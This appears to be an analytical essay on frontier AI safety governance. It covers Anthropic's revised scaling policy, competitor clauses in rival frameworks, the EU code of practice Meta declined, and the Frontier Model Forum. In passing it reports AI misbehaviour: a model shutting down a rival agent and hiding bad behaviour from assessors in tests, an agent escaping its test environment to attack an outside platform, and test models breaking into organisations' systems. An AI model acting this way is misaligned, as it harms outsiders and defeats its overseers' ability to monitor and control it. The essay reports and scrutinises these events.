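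Among the four, xAI is the best test of the Seoul commitments, because it had stayed out of the White House commitments and had no framework before Seoul. Because xAI had signed, the Midas Project could publicise its deadline, and journalists could quote its promise when Grok 4 came out without a safety report. The company eventually published a framework and has kept revising it, yet its overall grade on the index fell from a D to an F within a few months. In the model of total risk, a pledge does most good when it makes the riskiest developer more careful. The Seoul commitments led xAI, which has one of the weakest safety records, to write a policy, but there is little sign so far that the policy has made it more careful.

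## Company safety policies and the clauses about rivals

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, and has revised it eight times since. At first it promised to stop training stronger models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped the unconditional version of that promise, arguing that one company stopping alone may leave the world less safe. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also reserved the right to do less if their rivals do less.

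### How a threshold triggers safeguards

A capability threshold is an ability that would make a model's existing safeguards inadequate. One threshold, as currently worded, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic tests its models for such abilities. Under early versions of its policy, if it couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to put stricter safeguards in place before going ahead.

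Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, named after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. So if the models improved faster than the safeguards, Anthropic would have to wait. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, also describes this as a commitment to pause.

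The promise had exceptions from the start. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was heading towards catastrophe. A footnote in version 2 contained a broader clause about competitors. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the total risk from AI, including the risk from its own models, and press the American government to act.

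The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records how the rest of the policy changed.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaced fixed tests with a broader case that a model is far enough below each threshold; allowed six months instead of three between full assessments; added a threshold for speeding up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below |
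| 2.2, May 2025 | Removed sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry; introduced regular risk reports |
| 3.1 to 3.3, April and May 2026 | Stated that Anthropic may pause even where the policy doesn't require it; let its trustees request outside reviews; revised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
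| 3.4, July 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated AI research |

Anthropic had practical reasons for several of these changes. It found, for example, that assessing models every three months left its staff too little time to improve the tests. But in March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance, less than two months before it first applied ASL-3, the point at which the promise would have started to matter.

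### The stricter safeguards of May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. Anthropic had ruled out that its earlier models crossed the weapons threshold. It couldn't do so for Opus 4, although it hadn't established that the model had crossed it. The company added classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones, and tightened security around the model's weights.

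This is one of the better examples of a voluntary commitment changing a company's conduct. The written policy tied a particular finding to a particular response, and the response had drawbacks for the company. In October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the filters still blocked so much legitimate biology that biologists joked about them and competitors advertised their own models as more permissive. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a newsletter post by thezvi, reprints his account. Amodei was defending his company, but he had little reason to invent a complaint that might drive away customers.

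The policy may not have been necessary. Two months after Anthropic switched on its biological safeguards, OpenAI switched on comparable ones for its ChatGPT agent under its own framework. Both companies may have acted because they feared being blamed for an attack, and perhaps would have done so without a written policy. A policy can still make a difference by setting a deadline, since engineers have to finish the safeguards before the model can be released. Anthropic calls this a "forcing function" and counts it among the policy's successes.

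Anthropic also made the new standard easier to meet eight days before the release, when version 2.2 took effect and removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) than through theft. That argument is sensible for biological misuse, but a company that sets its own standard can change it a week before the deadline, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have delayed the model under the old wording.

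### What version 3 changed

Version 3 of Anthropic's safety policy contains two lists. The first sets out what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do. The second sets out the measures every frontier developer would have to take to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends much more for the industry than it promises to do itself. It recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong case that even the best-resourced states couldn't use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe, and that no employee, including the chief executive, could misuse the model. Its own promises are to complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, and test its models and safeguards more thoroughly. These steps are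 useful, but a company could take all of them and still fall short of the security it thinks necessary.

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It says that if it paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, so it relaxed its promise in anticipation of the problem.

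Some of Anthropic's promises remain unconditional. It says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against biological and chemical weapons. It must publish a risk report every three to six months and admit when its models pose a significant risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. At least 200 employees must see the full text of each report. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of the board, must approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway.

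The new policy also includes a promise to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that case. It must then match or exceed their safety measures, and delay if it needs time to do so.

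These commitments are conditional, and they reward rivals for being careful. But if a single careless competitor had a highly capable model, neither commitment would apply, because Anthropic would no longer be alone in the lead and its competitors would no longer all be careful. Even without such a competitor, clear evidence will be hard to get because developers conceal their unreleased models. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether a condition applies.

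thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts a promise not to proceed when proceeding would be dangerous among the commitments that the company abandoned. In a second post under the same title, thezvi calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change its contents at any time and readers have to trust the company's judgement. The post also reports the view of Peter Wildeford, an AI policy commentator, on what would count as failure. If Anthropic doesn't meet the standards it recommends to others, at least while it is ahead, its experiment in governing itself has largely failed. Wildeford's test is fair because it takes the argument about rivals seriously. A company with a comfortable lead can't blame its competitors for its own lack of safeguards.

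### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, tracks dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with high or critical capability in one of these areas without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

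Google DeepMind's wording is looser. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they protect society only if all relevant developers adopt similar ones. It adds that its own adoption "may depend on" whether others do the same. The framework sets no minimum for Google's safeguards and doesn't require the company to announce that it is lowering them.

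| Policy | What triggers the clause | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2 | A rival reaches or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangers the world | May lower its safeguards, if it admits the total risk and lobbies for regulation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards, if it announces this, adds no meaningful risk and stays more protective than the rival |
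| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | May decide not to apply its own |
| Anthropic, version 3 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its close rivals are careful | Must delay if its safeguards fall short |

### When the argument about rivals is sound

The clauses rest on the idea that one company's restraint may give another the lead without lowering the total risk. This is most convincing for misuse. Suppose 100 people want a model's help to make a virus, and a rival publishes an unguarded model that is as capable as the guarded ones. If 90 of them know about it and can run it, the other companies' filters can stop at most ten people. The filters still inconvenience as many honest biologists as before, so the case for loosening them is stronger.

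Loss of control differs from misuse because Anthropic's or OpenAI's own models are just as likely to escape control whether or not a rival monitors its models. In the formula for total risk, a large term for one developer is no reason to increase another's. A competitor clause therefore makes sense for filters on biology questions but makes very little sense for monitoring AI agents inside a company. OpenAI's clause covers misuse and self-improving AI, though its condition about overall risk ought to prevent most loosening of safeguards for the latter.

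Pausing is harder to judge because of risk displacement, though in the invented five-developer example, displacement seriously threatened the pledge only if the outsider was much more reckless than the others. Anthropic also counts its loss of influence as a reason not to pause. Amodei describes its strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier shows that careful development is possible and others follow. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 is some evidence for this. But staying at the frontier is also in Anthropic's commercial interest, and the argument gives a company in second place the same reason to keep going.

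Critics of competitor clauses fear that one careless developer could loosen everyone's rules. OpenAI would have to stay more protective than that developer, but this would require little if the developer had no safeguards. Small changes could also add up. Suppose each of five companies loosens its safeguards once, and each change raises the total risk by 3%, which the company considers negligible. Together they raise the risk by about 16%. Each company would measure its own contribution against a baseline that the others had already raised.

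OpenAI says it keeps its safeguards above the rival's to avoid a race to the bottom. The companies can also argue that an openly stated exception is better than a strict rule that they would quietly break under pressure. This argument works well for a clause with OpenAI's conditions, since the company's announcement would alert employees, customers and governments, but poorly for Google DeepMind's wording, which would let a company do less without telling anyone.

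So far, competition from careless rivals hasn't led companies to drop every safeguard. Zhipu released GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that refused none of SaferAI's dangerous tasks. Months later, Amodei wrote that Anthropic intended to keep its strict biological filters, even though competitors were using them as a selling point against it. The pressure to drop safeguards would be greater if a rival released a more capable model without them.

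### Karnofsky and the case for promises that can change

Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, argued in 2024 that developers should adopt "if-then" commitments early and expect to revise them. In such a commitment, a company promises to put certain safeguards in place if a model gains a certain ability, and to delay if the safeguards aren't ready. The science of measuring dangerous abilities was immature, and companies that waited for it to mature might have had no rules when the first dangerous models arrived. A rough promise would get them to start building safeguards and show which tests worked. Governments could later use that experience to write better laws.

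The changelog supports part of this. By 2024 Anthropic had concluded that reaching its original threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help did not justify ASL-3 safeguards, so it made the threshold a checkpoint that prompts further tests. It later found fixed lists of controls too rigid for models that didn't yet exist. If Anthropic had been unable to revise its policy, it might have spent years preparing for the wrong dangers, or published no policy in 2023 for fear of being stuck with it.

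Karnofsky also advocated version 3. According to thezvi, he considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals that a company reports on publicly. He wasn't at Anthropic when it made the original promises. The company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so in a narrow sense it kept its word by following its own revision procedure.

That doesn't help those who took the commitment to pause as a firm promise. thezvi argues that many people relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. Someone might have joined Anthropic, or opposed a strict law, because they believed the company would pause if it had to. Losing the one promise that would have cost the company most is harder for an employee to accept than a change in how often the company runs its tests.

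The reason for a revision therefore matters. Anthropic dropped the threshold on self-copying after learning something about the danger. It made its pause conditional because keeping the original rule might have been costly or futile, not because it had found that its models were safer than it had thought. Anthropic recognises a version of this distinction in its new Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of safety goals, where it says it will strive not to weaken a goal simply because it has failed to meet it.

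In a reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, Amodei defended the revisions as necessary flexibility. Calvin also objected to a separate, weaker framework that Anthropic wrote for legal compliance, which he said had no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Amodei pointed instead to the company's record, including the filters, its support for California's SB 53 and its refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. These decisions required sacrifices, so they are better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than a policy document. But a government can't infer from them what Anthropic will do in a situation it hasn't faced.

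### What outside reviewers made of the risk reports

Anthropic now decides case by case whether a risk is acceptable, so it matters whether anyone can check its reasoning. METR (2026), an outside group, reviewed part of the first risk report, which Anthropic published in February. It found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates research, and it expected the company to amend the public version.

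Anthropic published the second report, *Risk Report* (2026), in August. In it, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, a Japanese trade article, describes some of the tests behind the change, all controlled experiments that Anthropic designed to bring out dangerous tendencies. When several AI agents competed in a shared workspace, Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent. It also hid some of its bad behaviour from the people assessing it.

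Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

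The finding of low risk is only partly reassuring, because a model that is safe only because it can't yet do great harm becomes less safe as it improves, unless the safeguards improve too. The review was also fairly light, relying solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after the company commented on a draft.

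### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research itself, because every other danger could then arrive sooner. Models would cross it by replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other way to cross it is a "dramatic acceleration", in which Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, and further acceleration seems likely. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, measured by computing power and efficiency together, they would have to fit two years of progress into one and improve 81-fold.

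In July 2026 Anthropic specified that steady progress wouldn't meet the threshold, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI tools. It reasoned that the threshold is meant to detect a self-reinforcing process, and steady progress might continue at the same pace.

Four months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. The July clarification couldn't account for this result, because the overall pace had risen. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the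 same day, agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

METR had far more access this time, including to interviews with researchers and test scores for unreleased models. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He may well be right, but the redactions mean that competition has limited what the public can learn about the risk, as well as what Anthropic is willing to promise.

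On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended share-sale filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. McCandlish had already promised a report on where the company stood against its policy.

Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI development would have required matching safeguards, and Anthropic would have had to stop if it couldn't provide them. Under version 3.4, such a model brings closer scrutiny instead. If a risk report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic withholds important parts from the public, at least one outside reviewer must examine each section almost in full, and can publish criticism that reveals no confidential information. Anthropic may delay its models at any time, but must do so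 only if it has a clear lead or all its close competitors are careful. Twenty days after the filing, Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model.

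## The European code of practice that Meta refused to sign

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to meet those duties. Meta had signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments, but it refused to sign this code. It still has the same legal duties under the Act.

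### What the code asks for

Independent experts wrote the code in three chapters, which companies can sign separately. The transparency chapter includes a form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter helps companies write the copyright policy that the Act requires. Both chapters are relevant to every provider of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

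The Act describes these advanced models as having "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Act's duties, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can add other models. Systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk because it includes threats to fundamental rights. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) also lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and hacking among the dangers.

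The law requires companies with such models to test them, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these duties into detailed steps. A signatory writes a safety framework that sorts risks into tiers and specifies the safeguards for each tier. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. It runs quick tests at set points during development and a full risk assessment before release. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

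Several of the rules would close gaps in the Seoul commitments. A company must finalize its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, whereas xAI released Grok 4 while its policy was still a draft. It must also give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days. Each time it changes the framework, it has to record how and why. At least once a year after release, it must review whether it has followed the framework and list any failures.

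The company still sets its own tiers and decides whether a risk is acceptable. But a regulator can see its reasoning, which no one had a right to see under the Seoul text. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models, and thought it might influence expectations elsewhere.

### Who signed

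In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 at the start of August 2025. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but some companies may be missing from the later list for other reasons, such as a merger.

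Some companies signed with reservations. Google warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences. Mistral was among the European companies that had asked the EU to delay the Act by two years, but the Commission declined, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it said that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were overreach. It has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

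xAI signed the chapter that matters for catastrophic risk. If the code had been a single text, xAI might have refused to sign because it disliked the copyright rules. xAI announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign, and it published its overdue safety framework in August, when the Act's duties for new models took effect. This timing suggests that the approaching binding law may have done more than the Seoul pledge to get the framework written.

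No major Chinese developer is on the list. The Act also applies to Chinese developers that offer their models in the EU, and making a model available for download there counts as offering it.

Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code came out. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). His reasons were that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also said that Meta shared other businesses' concerns about overreach, according to the Reuters text in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*.

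### Whether the code overreaches

Kaplan's complaint has some substance, because the code, written by appointed experts, is far more specific than the Act that elected legislators passed. The Act requires companies to assess and reduce risks. Companies that sign the code also agree to forecast when their models will reach the next tier of danger and to promote a healthy risk culture among their staff. Someone could support both measures and still object to officials requesting them without a vote.

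The point about uncertainty also has some merit. Under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of obeying the Act, so a company could sign, take on a long list of detailed promises and still breach the law. The code also affects companies that reject it, because the Commission expects them to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code's. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the American government went further and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

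The main reply is that a duty to "assess and mitigate" risk, without further detail, would not tell companies what to do in practice. A company that rejects the code has even less certainty about what will satisfy the regulator. The code also allows other methods that make a model equally safe at lower cost, and it is not always stricter than the Act. A member of the European Parliament complained that the code seems to relax the Act's duty to keep records of energy use, and the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* reports that the Ombudswoman took up the matter.

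Meta's objection was legitimate, but it is a better argument against some of the code than against all of it. In the passages of his statement that reporters quoted, Kaplan doesn't identify any measure in the safety chapter that goes too far. Meta could have signed that chapter alone, as xAI did.

### What refusing costs

A company that refuses the code must still obey the law, so refusing mainly changes how it proves that it does, whereas refusing the White House or Seoul commitments freed a company from everything in them. Most of the table comes from a second European Commission *General FAQ*, which covers signing the code.

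| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under the AI Act | All apply | All apply |
| Proof of compliance | Following the code, which the Commission accepts as an adequate method | Another adequate method, which the company must explain to the AI Office |
| Supervision | Mostly checks that the company follows the code | Possibly more requests for information and for access to models |
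| Unfinished safeguards just after signing | Presumed good faith | No such assurance |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same, though Bertuzzi reports that signatories expect smaller fines |

For a company with revenue of €100 billion a year, the maximum fine would be €3 billion.

The law also changes the incentive to stay out of the code. In the earlier invented example of a self-enforcing pledge, each developer spent 2.5 units on restraint and could save all of it by leaving. Suppose the law alone makes an outsider spend 2 units on safety and another 0.7 proving separately that it complies. Staying out then costs 2.7 units, which is more than the 2.5 for signing. But if the code demands much more than the Act, as Meta says, complying with the Act might cost only 1 unit. With the 0.7 for proving compliance, staying out would cost 1.7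 units and save 0.8. A company that expects nobody to enforce the Act can ignore it and save the full 2.5, as it could without a law.

A legal minimum also limits the risk a refusal creates for everyone else. In the first worked example, the total risk was 5.9% if the fifth developer's risk stayed at 2%, and 4.9% if it signed and halved its risk. If it refused to sign but complying with the law cut its risk to 1.5%, the total would be 5.4%.

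Publishing a model's weights wouldn't free Meta from these duties. The Act spares makers of open-source models some paperwork, but this exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which probably include any new frontier model. In September, Meta was still undecided about whether to publish the weights of its Muse Spark 1.3 model, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

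However, a company can avoid most of these duties by keeping a model out of Europe, even though a pandemic that began elsewhere with the model's help would still reach Europe. A fine based on revenue may also be hard to collect from a foreign developer that gives its weights away and has no European business.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, as planned, although the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028. The office can now demand information, test models itself, order changes and impose fines. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before these powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

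Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but the requests had been reported by the 26th.) The office asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. It also sent requests about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies. Mätzler infers that the office expects companies to have signed the code by now or to have met its three chapters in another way.

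The Commission didn't name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the safety requests hadn't gone to every provider because her staff had already been in close contact with some. Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral didn't immediately answer when the news site Euractiv asked whether they had received one (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Meta has had more questions than the signatories, which was supposed to be the main drawback of refusing to sign.

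The only two companies publicly linked to safety requests from the AI Office, OpenAI and Anthropic, have both signed the code. In July an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of three organisations. The AI Office asked both companies for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) notes that in November the Commission asked them for more, including how many incidents had happened and what they had changed since. These cases show that an incident attracts more attention than not signing, but they don't show that signing fails to reduce scrutiny, since any regulator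 would have questioned companies whose models had just attacked outsiders.

No investigation of Meta under the AI Act was publicly known by early December 2026, and the requests for information are only a step that may precede one. Meta had still not signed the code at the end of July (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*), and it wasn't on the Commission's list in September. In July it did sign a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content (Bug.hr, *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika*). Signing that code doesn't affect a company's duties for general-purpose models (Garina, 2026, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*), but Meta's decision to sign suggests that it objects to particular texts rather than to European codes as such.

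Signatories have not always obeyed the Act they promised to follow. It requires companies to publish a summary of their models' training data. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found no such summary from OpenAI or Google, which had signed the whole code, or from xAI. Small open-source teams had produced good ones. This requirement has little to do with catastrophic risk, but it is one of the easiest to check, so it is discouraging that leading signatories did not meet it.

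The code's effect now depends largely on whether the AI Office uses its powers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. An open letter summarised by Uuk objects that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The EU also faces pressure to hold back. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under a separate competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would face serious consequences.

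### Meta's safety work before and after the refusal

Meta has expanded its published safety work since refusing to sign the code. In April 2026 it replaced the framework it had published for the Paris summit with a broader version that it calls more rigorous (*Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, 2026). The new framework covers chemical and biological dangers, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta also began publishing safety reports on its new models that give the evidence for its decision to launch them.

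One of these reports, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026), shows the framework in use. It found that the model reached the "high risk" threshold before Meta added safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta released the model after concluding that the safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". Anthropic had followed much the same sequence with Claude Opus 4 a year earlier, and in both cases the company judged its own safeguards.

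The companies that signed the code differ in how their safety frameworks compare with Meta's. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, Meta's grade for safety frameworks was below those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had all signed the code, but above those of Mistral, which had signed the whole code, and xAI, which had signed only the safety chapter. Anthropic also made its promise to pause conditional in February 2026, even though it had signed the code.

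There is no sign that refusing to sign the code made Meta less careful in what it publishes. EU law may be part of the reason, since Meta had to be able to show the AI Office a credible alternative to the code. California's new law also required a published framework, and Meta's new AI division and more capable model may also have contributed. Nobody can say which of these mattered most, or whether Meta would have done more if it had signed.

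### Little sign of damage to Meta's reputation

There is no clear public evidence that Meta lost customers, investors or staff because it rejected the code. Its shares rose by as much as 4.7% when it released its Muse Wonder model in October 2026 and said it had caught up with ChatGPT and Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). The missing signature didn't prevent that rise, but the rise isn't evidence of what investors thought of the code. Some losses would be hard to see from outside, because a European bank that chose another supplier or an engineer who turned down a job offer would have had no reason to announce it.

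By refusing to sign, Meta gave up the extra trust that the Commission promises to signatories. The refusal did Meta no visible harm with the US administration, which had attacked the Commission for pressing American firms to sign. In September 2026, Meta was one of the six companies in the White House accord.

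## Industry bodies and the developers they leave out

Meta read the European code and refused to sign it. It was also absent when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, the first industry body for frontier AI safety, in July 2023, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had refused to join, failed to qualify or never been invited. Meta has since joined, and rivals now use the Forum to warn each other about threats. Three of its founders now plan a stricter body, which has revived the argument about who should belong to such groups.

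### Meta outside the Forum, then inside

In their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the four founders required new members to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to making them safe, and contribute to the Forum's work. They defined frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, that definition ruled out every model then on the market, so the founders had plenty of discretion over whom to admit.

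Eight days before the launch, Meta had released Llama 2 free for research and commercial use, as Confino reported in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source* (2023). Llama 2 was weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4, so Meta's models may not have been capable enough for membership. The founders may also have objected to Llama 2's open weights, or Meta may have stayed out because it disliked their plans.

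After Stein-Perlman (2023) posted the Forum's announcement online in *Frontier Model Forum*, one commenter was pleased that Meta wasn't on the list. The commenter reasoned that members must have agreed to give up something risky that Meta wanted to keep doing, and that staying out would be terrible publicity for Meta. Stein-Perlman also thought Meta was bad at safety, but doubted that the founders had shut it out and was more surprised that they had included Microsoft. In *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*, Harrison Dupré thought Meta might have reason to complain of a snub. She called the Forum mostly symbolic, since no government could enforce its rules. The newsletter article *AI watchmen* was cautiously optimistic but found it unclear how open-source developers would fit in.

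Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024. According to the Forum, both had to show that they were developing or deploying frontier models and had a record of building in safeguards. Two months later Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1, its most capable model at the time. Membership evidently didn't require Meta to give up open release, so the commenter had read too much into Meta's earlier absence.

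The Frontier Model Forum's membership conditions are more specific now. According to its *Membership* page, a company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety, publish guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks, and show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside evaluations and help fund the Forum for at least three years.

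In July 2026, TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* described xAI as the only major frontier developer outside the Forum. That is true only among American companies, since Mistral and the Chinese developers aren't members either. It is unclear whether xAI ever applied, but it would probably struggle to meet the condition about delaying releases, because its framework tied risk thresholds only loosely to release decisions. The four Forum members in the Future of Life Institute's July index took the top four places, well ahead of xAI. Membership is therefore a fair sign that a developer is careful, though three of those four wrote the original conditions, and the Forum may not have contributed to their lead.

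### What the members have shared

Besides publishing technical reports, the Forum has allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations, its director told a congressional subcommittee in June (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). That is a modest sum for six companies of this size over nearly three years.

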